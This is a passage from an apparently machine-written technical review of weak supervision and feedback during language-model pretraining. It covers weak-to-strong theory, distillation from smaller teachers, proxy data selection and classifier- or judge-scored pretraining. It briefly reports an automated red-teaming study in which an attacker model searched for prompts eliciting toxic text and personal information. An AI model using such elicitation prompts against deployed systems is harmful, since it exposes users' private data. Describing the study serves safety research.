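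More pretraining doesn't always prepare a model better for later training. Wen, Wu and colleagues gave two OLMo3-32B checkpoints the same further training in mathematics and then tested them on difficult science questions. The checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, and the one taken at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining kept improving OLMo-1B as a base model but sometimes made it worse after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of damage in their experiment because they kept the pretrained model frozen.

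### Pretraining as a better starting point

Yao and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why students need pretraining. It reduces the student to a single direction in a space with d dimensions:

1. Each input is a random point. The points are spread equally in every direction except one, where the variance is greater by an amount λ. This dominant direction stands for the main concept in the pretraining text.
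2. The correct answer depends only on the point's position along a "true" direction. The supervisor uses a somewhat different direction, so some of its labels are wrong.
3. Pretraining finds the direction in which the data varies most, without any labels. The student starts there, and the weak labels determine which end of that direction is positive.
4. The student takes one small step for each new weak label, adjusting its direction to fit the supervisor's answer better.

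Let r be the distance between the student's direction and the true one, with each drawn as an arrow of length 1. Yao and colleagues proved that within some region around the truth, the weak labels on average pull the student towards the truth with a strength of at least

μr − φ

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student back towards the truth, and φ is the most the supervisor's systematic errors can distort that pull. The net pull is towards the truth when r is larger than φ/μ, but the supervisor's errors can cancel it when r is smaller.

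The size of the region depends on the task. Its edge is at an angle from the truth whose cosine is τ, so a τ close to 1 means a narrow region. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The dominant direction must stand out enough for pretraining to find it. If α is the number of examples per dimension, λ must exceed √((1 + τ²) / (α(1 − τ²))).
2. The dominant direction must be close enough to the true one to start the student inside the region. The cosine of the angle between them has to exceed τ by a margin, which is smaller when λ is large.
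3. The supervisor's bias must be small enough, with φ at most μ√((1 − τ)/2).
4. The learning rate must be low enough that noise from individual examples doesn't push the student out of the region.

Harder tasks have narrower regions, which makes all four conditions stricter. With one example per dimension and a region extending 46° from the truth (τ = 0.7), λ must be above 1.7 and φ at most 0.39μ. If the region extends only 18° (τ = 0.95), λ must be above 4.4 and φ at most 0.16μ.

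Under these conditions, after T weak labels,

expected r² ≤ k · D₀ + (1 − k) · D∞

apart from a small term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ is 2 − 2τ, the squared distance from the truth to the region's edge. The weight k is (1 − δμ/d)^T, where δ sets the step size, so it starts at 1 and falls as training continues. The bound therefore moves from D₀ towards the error floor

D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where G measures the noise in a single example. If D₀ is 0.6 and D∞ is 0.2, the bound is 0.4 by the time k has fallen to 0.5. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the floor. The second part comes from the supervisor's bias, and more labels from the same supervisor don't reduce it.

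The bound alone can't show that a student overtakes its supervisor. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student is closer to the truth before its first step. If the supervisor is inside, φ must be at least μ times the supervisor's distance from the truth, which makes the floor D∞ higher than the square of that distance. The theorem does show that a biased supervisor won't move a well-prepared student out of the region.

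In one simulation, a student started further from the truth than its supervisor and ended up closer, provided the learning rate was neither too low nor too high. A simple calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose the student's direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the truth, the supervisor's has 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. The direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.58 with the truth, so a student moving towards its supervisor could pass closer to the truth than the supervisor is. In the longer simulations, students that kept training eventually drifted back towards the supervisor's level of error.

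### Whether pretraining is necessary

Yao and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining. In their mathematical model, a student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the true direction. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01. Adapting an earlier proof, they show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

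That proof applies to target functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend, such as z³ − 3z. With these targets, a student that starts nearly at right angles to the true direction gets almost no signal about which way to turn, whereas a linear trend would give it a much clearer one. Yao and colleagues use these harder functions to represent skills such as complex reasoning, but they don't show that judging helpfulness is hard in this sense.

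The proof may also describe a different kind of failure from the one in the language models. Training a linear head with a standard classification loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. The early checkpoints more likely failed because their activations contained too little usable information about which reply was better. Correct labels wouldn't fix that, and probes trained on them also did worse at early checkpoints. The early failures therefore seem to reflect a general difficulty in learning the task rather than a problem specific to weak labels.

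In other theories, the effect appears in students that were not pretrained, including the random-feature networks whose training stops early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that the effect occurs when a simpler linear network supervises a two-layer convolutional network, a design often used for images. The student can fit the noise in its training examples without much harm when data is moderately scarce. When data is plentiful, it improves early in training but gets worse if training continues.

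Yao and colleagues accept such results and limit their claim to large language models. Their experiments support an even narrower claim, that on two preference tasks, a linear head on a 7B model could beat a 1B supervisor only after the 7B model had undergone some pretraining.

### The timing problem

The checkpoint study used weak labels only after the pretraining that produced each checkpoint. It trained only the head on them, which left the underlying model unchanged, and did not resume pretraining afterwards. The study is good evidence for the first of the three claims, that pretraining prepares a model for weak supervision, but it is not evidence that weak feedback during pretraining makes a model more capable or shapes its behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to add a weak signal partway through pretraining, continue the run, and compare the result with a control.

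The early failures point to a difficulty with giving feedback that early in pretraining. The student then has little knowledge to elicit, and a trained 1B supervisor is still the stronger model, so any help it gives is ordinary teaching. Later, the student has more knowledge to elicit and may be stronger than the supervisor, but much of its pretraining is over.

Rewards have a similar problem, because a model can earn them for good answers only if it sometimes produces such answers. Suppose an imperfect checker accepts every right answer and one in twenty wrong ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, about 70% of the rewarded answers are wrong, compared with about 5% if it is right half the time. The checker is therefore much less useful early in pretraining.

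Reinforcement learning with correct feedback can work early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, this raised accuracy on school-level problems from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% figure leaves out failed runs. At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds didn't improve at all.

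The pretraining text made a large difference. A fifth of it was mathematics, far more than in a typical web-based mix. On harder, competition-style problems, reinforcement learning was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gain, but moving to a 4B model didn't. Bansal and colleagues also found that the more often a checkpoint could solve problems within several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. These rewards were correct, so the results show when a model can start to benefit from good feedback, and that point might come later with a weak supervisor.

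Waiting too long to start reinforcement learning can also reduce its benefit. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied how many difficult problems a model saw during pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when the model had seen some, but not many. It then raised the share of even harder problems the model could solve within 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. When pretraining had already covered the difficult problems well, the gain was modest.

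A signal that teaches a model new abilities works best at a different stage of pretraining from one that elicits abilities the model already has. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes attempts to distill a small model into a larger one during pretraining. The small teacher sped up early training, but the gain over the whole run was fairly small, and larger students benefited for a shorter period. Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, therefore use a small teacher only early in training, then return to ordinary next-token prediction.

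Timing also matters for signals about behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data, including refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, from the beginning or after 20% or 60% of the run. Before the safety data was added, the models trained only on text rated safe. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. With a decoding method that uses warning tags in the training data to avoid harmful continuations, starting from the beginning worked best.

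Introducing safety data earlier also made it easier for a linear probe to tell safe text from harmful text. Since probe accuracy was associated with successful weak supervision in the checkpoint study, an early signal might make a model easier to supervise later, even if it has little immediate effect on behaviour. However, Sam and colleagues didn't try weak labels on their models. The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so the effect on the probes could come from the amount of data as well as its timing.

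## Pretraining experiments with smaller models as teachers or data selectors

The most direct form of weak feedback in pretraining is to have a large model learn from a smaller model's predictions. This can make the large model slightly better than ordinary pretraining would, as long as it also learns from the real text or stops using the smaller model early. If a weak model's predictions replace the real text entirely, the large model ends up about as good as the weak one. Small models have been more useful for choosing the text that a larger model trains on.

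### The mixed loss

Researchers call the supervisor in distillation the teacher, even when it is the weaker model. A mixed loss trains the student on two targets at once, the token that actually came next and the teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_teacher

L_text is the ordinary next-token loss. L_teacher is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, so it is zero when they match. With α = 0 the teacher has no effect, and with α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

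Suppose a training passage reads "She poured herself a cup of tea", and the student has to predict the last word. The teacher gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and all other words 10%. Minimizing the mixed loss is the same as training towards a blend of the actual word and the teacher's probabilities. With α = 0.2, the blended target for "tea" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. For "coffee" it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the other words share the remaining 0.02. The student can therefore learn from this one passage that "coffee" was also likely. Without the teacher, it would need to see many similar passages.

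A bad teacher might give "sand" a probability of 0.60 and "tea" only 0.10. With α = 0.2, the target is still 0.82 for "tea" and 0.12 for "sand". With α = 1, the target for "sand" is 0.60, so the student learns the mistake.

### One student and 24 teachers

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained teachers of four sizes, from 0.7B to 8B parameters, on six amounts of educational web text, from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. They then used each of the 24 teachers to help pretrain a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens, trying six values of α from 0.2 to 1. For comparison, they trained a student with no teacher on the same text in the same order.

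They measured perplexity on unseen text from the same collection and on 11 other collections, including news, code and legal documents. They also measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the percentage improvement over the plain student for some of the teachers, with the best α for each measure. A positive number always means a better student:

| Teacher's size | Teacher's training tokens | Perplexity, same collection | Perplexity, other collections | Benchmark accuracy |
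|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B | 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B | 300 billion | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 10 billion | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7B | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8B | 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8B | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens was smaller than the student, was trained on less text, and was much worse at predicting it. It still raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, although both kinds of perplexity got worse. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved all three measures. The 0.7B and 1.7B teachers trained on only 10 billion tokens made all three worse.

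Better teachers did not always produce better students. The 8B teacher's benchmark accuracy rose from 42.7% to 46.6% between 30 billion and 300 billion training tokens, but its student's gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8%. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports the same pattern for image classifiers. It suggests that a very accurate and confident teacher gives nearly all its probability to the right answer, so its predictions add little to the correct label. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found that students also find it harder to match a better teacher's probabilities.

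### How large the gains are

The 1.3% gain is an average of relative changes. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%. Three benchmarks account for almost all of the 1.3%, and the plain student scored close to chance on each of them. On a test of common sense, for example, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.6%, a relative gain of 9%, but random guessing would score 20%. On elementary science questions and a sentence-completion test, where the plain student did much better than chance, the teacher lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

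Differences this large can arise by chance between training runs. Lu and Liu trained pairs of models that differed only in random seed, and average accuracy differed by 0.2 points between the two 1.7B models and by 0.7 points between the two 3.8B models. The plain and distilled students shared a seed, which should remove some of this noise but probably not all.

The choice of α also makes distillation look better than it is. Lu and Liu picked the best of six values using the same test scores they report. The best of six noisy scores will usually look good even if α makes no difference. They got similar results when they picked a single α per teacher for all the tests, but that choice still relied on the test scores.

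One longer experiment avoids most of this problem because it used only α = 0.2. The plain student, the distilled students and their teachers all trained on 300 billion tokens. Distillation from the 0.7B teacher improved perplexity on the other collections by 2.4% and benchmark accuracy by 0.3%, but worsened perplexity on the original collection by 0.8%.

The perplexity results are better evidence that a weak teacher can help. A 0.7B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens predicted text worse than the plain student on 11 of the 12 collections, but the student distilled from it did better than the plain student on all 12. On a collection of documented code, perplexity was 22.8 for the teacher, 20.8 for the plain student and 19.2 for the distilled student. However, the teacher had trained on twice as much text as the student, so it may have passed on information from text the student never saw.

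The benefit shrank as the student grew. When teacher and student were both trained on 50 billion tokens, a 0.7B teacher improved benchmark accuracy by 1.3% for a 0.7B student, 0.7% for a 1.7B student and 0.3% for a 3.8B student, but lowered it by 0.3% for an 8B student. In the 2023 language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap. If the pretraining trend continues, weak teachers will be least useful for the models furthest ahead of them.

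### Learning from the teacher alone

Because most of the target came from real text in the experiments with weak teachers, the students always had a way to correct the teacher's mistakes. Lu and Liu also tried α = 1, which removes this correction. The table gives perplexities on the original collection for students of the 0.7B teachers. The plain student's perplexity was 12.2, and lower is better:

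| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher | Student, teacher alone | Student, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 billion | 13.7 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| 300 billion | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.1 |

Students that learned from the teacher alone ended up close to the teacher's level. With the plain student as the strong ceiling, PGR is only about 0.06 for the teacher trained on 30 billion tokens and negative for the two best-trained teachers.

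This result is much worse than in the 2023 language experiments, probably because this student started with no knowledge and received 50 billion targets from the teacher. The copying also fits Medvedev and colleagues' theory of students trained for a long time on unlimited labels.

Lu and Liu found signs of copying at lower values of α too, in a separate analysis with a 0.5B teacher. They compared each student's ten most likely next tokens with those of the teacher and the plain student. As α rose, the overlap with the teacher grew relative to the overlap with the plain student.

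### Knowledge from the teacher or milder targets

The gains from the mixed loss might have little to do with what the teacher has learned. The loss might instead act mainly as a regularizer, which helps by discouraging overconfidence. A target of 100% for a single token pushes the student towards overconfidence, so any method that softens the target might help. Label smoothing does this without a teacher. In the earlier example, it could also set the target for "tea" to 0.90, but it would spread the other 0.10 evenly over the vocabulary instead of giving most of it to "coffee".

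Lu and Liu argue against this explanation. By their calculation, label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where the model is most overconfident. They sorted tokens by how uncertain the plain student was about them and found that distillation improved perplexity by only 0% to 1% on the easiest tokens, but by 4% to 12% on the hardest.

This is evidence against one regularizer, but the label-smoothing curve comes from a formula, which Lu and Liu did not check by training a student with label smoothing. A stronger test would train one student with smoothed labels and another on the teacher's probabilities shuffled among the wrong tokens. If a student trained with the real teacher did better than both, the teacher's preference for "coffee" over "sand" would have to matter.

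Their second argument is that distillation improved the student's perplexity by 30% to 40% on tokens that the teacher predicted well and the plain student did not, but made it 55% to 65% worse on tokens that only the plain student predicted well. The student may have taken on both the teacher's knowledge and its mistakes, but part of this pattern would appear without any teacher. Almost any other model will tend to do better on tokens selected because one model did badly on them, and worse on tokens selected because that model did well.

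### Using the teacher only at the beginning

Rawat and colleagues had already used a smaller teacher to improve a larger model in 2024. Their teacher had 1.5B parameters and their student 2.8B, and both trained on 545 billion tokens. The student learned from a mixed loss, with α at about 0.67, for the first 36,000 of its 208,000 steps, and then from the real text alone.

The average scores on 28 benchmarks were:

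| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher | 42.6 |
| 2.8B student, no teacher | 47.3 |
| 2.8B student, teacher throughout | 44.4 |
| 2.8B student, teacher at the beginning | 47.9 |

The student that kept its teacher throughout did better than the teacher but much worse than the plain student. Keeping the teacher lowered the student's score by almost three points, which comparing it only with the teacher would not have shown.

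The student trained with the two-stage schedule scored 0.6 points higher than the plain student. About 0.4 points of this came from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage. The two-stage student also did better after fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, for example, it scored 34.9% and the plain student 31.8%.

The larger benefit was speed. After 146,000 steps, the two-stage student had already passed the plain student's final average. Running the teacher adds about an eighth to the compute for the early steps, so the net saving is about 28%. The saving changes little if the last-word test is left out, because the two averages are then almost equal.

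The theory behind the schedule is a trade-off between two kinds of error. The word that follows a passage is partly a matter of chance, since someone might have poured tea or coffee. Training on single outcomes makes the student's lessons noisy, and the teacher's probabilities reduce this noise. But if they are wrong, they also pull the student in the wrong direction. In simplified form, the bound is

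student's error ≤ training loss + noise term + 4Mαd

where d is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and M is the largest possible loss on one token. Raising α shrinks the noise term but increases the last term, especially when the teacher is bad.

A weak teacher is fairly accurate on easy text but not on hard text. Neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first, so Rawat and colleagues use the teacher while the student is learning those and remove it before its mistakes on hard text matter much. To check this, they sorted news-summarization examples into easy, medium and hard by how well the teacher did on them. At the end of the first stage, the distilled student did better than a student trained without the teacher on the easy examples and worse on the medium and hard ones. By the end of training, it did better on the easy and medium examples and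 about the same on the hard ones.

*Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses a similar idea, but changes how much weight the teacher gets during training because the larger student eventually becomes better than the teacher. In all of this work, the teacher mainly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments it elicits knowledge the student already has.

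### The cost of the teacher

The 28% saving doesn't account for training the teacher. A training step for the 1.5B model takes about half as much compute as one for the 2.8B model, and the teacher trained for all 208,000 steps. Training it just to help this student would therefore have more than canceled out the saving. Rawat and colleagues point out that developers often have a suitable model already, from an earlier generation or from small-scale tests.

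In Lu and Liu's results, training for longer was a much better use of computation than training with a teacher. The teacher that matched the student in size and training reduced the student's perplexity on the original collection from 12.2 to 12.1. A 1.7B model trained without a teacher for twice as long, on 100 billion tokens, reached 11.2.

Busbridge and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a larger scale. They trained models of 143M to 12.6B parameters, with students learning only from their teacher's probabilities. Given enough computation, some students outperformed smaller teachers, but ordinary pretraining was usually better for the larger students. Every teacher tested improved a 198M student over ordinary pretraining, while a 1.82B student benefited only from the teachers trained with the most computation.

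Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't achieve a lower loss than ordinary pretraining, given enough data and computation. With limited computation, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or will help to train several students. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, the researchers recommend ordinary pretraining instead.

### Small models that choose the text

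A larger model has less opportunity to copy a small model's mistakes when the small model only selects the training text. In perplexity pruning, developers keep the documents on which the small model's perplexity falls within a chosen range. Very low perplexity can indicate repetitive boilerplate, and very high perplexity garbled text. The method can also discard valuable documents, because a small model may assign a difficult mathematical proof as high a perplexity as nonsense.

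Rawat and colleagues used a related method to choose text for the first stage of their schedule. They wanted passages that were hard for the teacher but still possible to learn from, and they found them in three steps:

1. An early checkpoint of the teacher computes its loss on each token of a passage. The finished teacher would be a worse choice because it has already trained on much of the text.
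2. The method discounts any token that is not among the checkpoint's ten most likely predictions, since such tokens may be noise.
3. The passage's score is the median of the remaining losses, and the passages with the highest scores go into the first stage.

This raised the student's average score from 47.9 to 48.3, a smaller gain than the two-stage schedule itself had given.

Other methods use proxy runs, in which developers train small models to find which text is best for a large one. DoReMi (2023) uses them to set the proportions of different kinds of text. It trains a small reference model, then a small proxy model, and increases the share of the kinds of text on which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. The large model then trains on the resulting mixture. A simpler approach is to train one small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset that produces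 the best model. Developers can also have judge models score or rewrite documents, but those models are often stronger than the student.

### Whether small models' choices hold for larger ones

Proxy runs are useful only if the best text for a small model is also the best for a large one. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this with 25 datasets and models of up to 1B parameters. It ranked the datasets by the performance of 150M-parameter models, then checked each pair of datasets at 1B. The ranking was correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

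*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses proxy models to estimate how individual training examples affect performance on a particular task, then selects the most helpful ones. A 760M model trained on the selected text did much better than one trained on randomly selected text, whatever the size of the proxy. Proxies that used somewhat less computation than the 760M model were as useful as one of the same size. The benefit began to fall only when the proxy used about a quarter as much computation as the 760M model.

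A dataset's ranking can also depend on the details of the small training run. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, filters and deduplication. Some recipes used a perplexity filter based on a model that only counts short word sequences in Wikipedia. They trained small models of 70M to 125M parameters and larger ones of up to 1B, and tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each recipe, as a developer would.

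At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the small models' ranking of the data recipes and a larger model's ranking was below 0.75. Even a slight change in learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets for the same small model. When Wang and colleagues trained the small models at a learning rate well below the usual level, the correlation rose above 0.92.

They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in the model's test loss is roughly

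−ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the direction of the step matches what the test requires, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A reduces it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B looks better. A very low learning rate makes the second term negligible, and the ranking then depends mostly on how relevant the text is. Wang and colleagues found that this ranking changes little with model size. It also agrees well with the ranking after each dataset has its own best settings.

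In these results, small models were fairly reliable data selectors at the sizes tested. The largest models had 1B parameters, so the results show only that rankings hold when models grow roughly tenfold. The most capable current models are far larger. A dataset too difficult for any model under 1B parameters might be very useful to one of them, but a small proxy would probably reject it.

### Applying the three tests

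The first test is whether the supervisor is weaker than the finished student. Lu and Liu's smaller, briefly trained teachers are clearly weaker, and so is Rawat and colleagues' 1.5B model. A proxy model is weaker too, but it is only partly a supervisor. Developers use it to measure a dataset's effect, but they judge the result against held-out text or benchmarks with correct answers. Perplexity pruning is a purer case of weak supervision, because developers use the small model's own scores to decide which data to keep.

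On the second test, the students usually outperform their supervisors, but mostly because of their size and the real text they train on. In Lu and Liu's experiments, students with weak teachers did only slightly better than students trained without a teacher. The gains were somewhat clearer in Rawat and colleagues' experiments, where the main benefit was shorter training time. Selecting data with small proxy models also passes this test, since it did much better than random selection in *Small-to-Large Generalization*.

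The third test needs a ceiling to compare results against. For distillation, the ideal teacher would give the true probability of every next token, but nobody has one. When the student learns only from the teacher, ordinary training on real text can serve as the ceiling, and weak teachers recovered almost none of the gap. For data selection, the ceiling is the choice a full-sized model would make. The smaller proxies in *Small-to-Large Generalization* came close to that choice until their compute fell to about a quarter of the full amount.

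A weak model therefore seems more useful for selecting a stronger model's training data than for providing its training targets. One likely reason is that most of the selected documents come from people with more knowledge than the weak model. The stronger model can learn from all of their content, including material too difficult for the weak model.

These studies all measured capability, using perplexity, benchmark scores and training time. They did not test whether a small model's honesty or caution could pass to a larger one. The closest measure is one of Lu and Liu's benchmarks, which asks models to pick the true answer over common misconceptions. The student scored 21.4% without a teacher, 21.9% with a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, and 19.1% with one trained on 50 billion. These differences look like noise. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the student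 knew more facts, since a model can recognize a true answer and still give a false one when asked.

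## Pretraining experiments with scores from classifiers and judge models

Classifiers and judge models can rate text for insults, private information or invented facts, so their scores can influence how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Researchers have found that using such scores during pretraining sharply reduces the problems they measure. Most of the scorers were at least as good as the student at recognizing the problem, so the results are better evidence that feedback works in pretraining than that weak feedback does.

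### Tagging text as good or bad

This line of work goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers pretrained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. They had three goals and used an automatic scorer for each:

| Goal | Scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | Detoxify, a classifier trained on a collection of comments rated for toxicity | Probability that a sentence is toxic |
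| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which looks for patterns such as email addresses and uses a small model to find names | Items found per character |
| Follow Python's style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks the guide's rules | Violations per character |

The "human preferences" in the title reached the models only through these proxies. Nobody read and rated the pretraining text itself.

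The most successful method was conditional training, which works as follows:

1. The scorer rates every sentence, or every line of code.
2. The researchers put a tag in front of it, "good" if the score passes a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. For toxicity, a sentence was good only if Detoxify gave it a probability of about 0.06% or less. For the other two goals, a single detected item or violation made it bad.
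3. The model trains on the tags and the text together, with the usual next-token objective.
4. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with the good tag and stops the model from producing the bad one.

Suppose a forum post reads "The referee missed the foul. What an idiot." The first sentence gets the good tag and the second gets the bad one. The model learns from both sentences, but it learns to predict insults after the bad tag. About 1% of sentences had no tag, which made the models slightly better at handling ordinary text.

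Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods and with ordinary pretraining. The last column gives the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each task, for the models trained to avoid toxicity:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Same as other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Tagged as bad | 71.4 |
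| Filtering | Documents with low average scores removed, the rest repeated | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Its tokens made less likely | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Less weight if it scores below what the model predicts | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Less weight | 58.2 |

The average toxicity of 4,096 generated samples was 1.41% after ordinary pretraining and 0.11% after conditional training. Filtering also worked well and was the best method for code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three goals. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly. Only conditional training had one of the best trade-offs on all three goals, although it did worse than ordinary pretraining on programming problems.

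The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behaviour. After ten rounds, the models with conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but the attacks were becoming more effective. For personal information, the worst prompt found for the conditionally trained model was a list of email addresses, which drew out 58 items per 1,000 characters, compared with 36 for the ordinary model's worst prompt.

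### Feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

To imitate the usual order of pretraining followed by post-training, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used the scores only for the remaining pretraining. All the models trained on the same text in the same order.

Using the scores throughout training worked best on all three goals. The model with conditional training from the start produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters. The best result was 1.8 when feedback covered the second half of training and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. The models that had feedback from the start also resisted attacks better. On personal information, attackers needed ten rounds to do as much damage to one of these models as they did to a fine-tuned model in one.

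This comparison confounds the timing of the feedback with its amount. The model trained with scores from the start had feedback on twice as many tokens as one fine-tuned model and ten times as many as the other. Korbak and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends closely on how much feedback a model gets.

Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage with this method because the tags were new to the model. The model's behaviour and abilities got noticeably worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because their results were not competitive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lot of feedback during pretraining works, but weaker evidence that early feedback is better than an equal amount of late feedback.

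The models were also very small. Korbak and colleagues mention one larger follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, in which tagging only a fraction of the pretraining text gave good results for toxicity.

### What happens to the classifier's mistakes

Detoxify has about 124 million parameters, the same as the student, but its training on labelled comments makes it an expert supervisor, not a weak one. The style checker is an even stronger supervisor, since it applies the rules the student is supposed to follow.

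Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to train the models and to grade them, so a mistake in the scores could go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of sentences are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless sentences. The text tagged as good then includes toxic sentences amounting to 0.2% of all text and harmless sentences amounting to 93.1%. A model that reproduces the good text faithfully will be toxic about 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the original rate, but the same classifier would measure its toxicity as zero.

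It matters which sentences the classifier misses. If every missed sentence is a sarcastic insult, the model will produce sarcastic insults as often as before, or slightly more often. Random misses are less of a problem for any one kind of insult, but they still affect what the model writes. In the fine-tuning experiments, a student could ignore random errors because it only had to find the most likely answer, but a model that generates text tends to reproduce the whole mixture it has seen, including the rare bad sentences.

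Conditional training has one protection against the scorer's mistakes. The scorer rates only existing documents, so training doesn't reward the student for producing new text that the scorer overrates. This protection disappears when the scorer rates the student's own writing.

### A judge that compares continuations

Self-Improving Pretraining, which Meta introduced in January 2026, uses scores in this second way. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe it as pretraining on passages instead of single tokens:

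1. The researchers cut a document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens.
2. They collect possible continuations. These can include the original text, a rewrite by a stronger model, and up to 16 attempts by the student.
3. A judge model scores them. For safety it gives a yes-or-no verdict, and for quality it compares continuations in pairs. For factuality it looks for false statements, using the original text as a reference.
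4. The student usually trains on the best and the worst continuation with direct preference optimization, a loss that makes the first more likely relative to the second. A simpler version just trains the student to predict the best one.

Early in training, the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite, because the student can't yet write well. The student's own attempts win more often as it improves. This helps with the timing problem with rewards in a practical way, because the student has good text to learn from even when all its own attempts are bad.

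The main experiments continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4B parameters. A fine-tuned 8B model judged safety, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged quality and factuality:

| Goal of the training | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (% of comparisons won against the starting model) | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality (average of several tests) | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
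| Safety (average of five tests) | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The share of safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 93.4% on held-out text from the training collection, but only from 39.5% to 49.0% on a set of requests that a model should refuse.

Rewarding one trait could also affect another. Training for safety lowered factuality to 38.0, while training for quality raised safety to 84.9 and training for factuality raised it to 85.1. Those last two runs used cleaner text than the safety run, but additional ordinary pretraining on the same clean text left safety at about 77. More than half of the improvement in safety may therefore be possible without having the judge explicitly rate safety.

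The method is slow because comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 judgments for each passage. With eight attempts, comparing each one with a single reference instead of with the others lowered the quality score from 84.3 to 72.1.

### Rewrites and safe nonsense

The researchers also trained the 1.4B model from scratch with the 8B judge, using one attempt per passage. Quality here is the percentage of comparisons won against the original, fully pretrained Llama model:

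| Training target | Safety | Quality on ordinary text | Quality on unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewrites, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Better of rewrite and student's attempt | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

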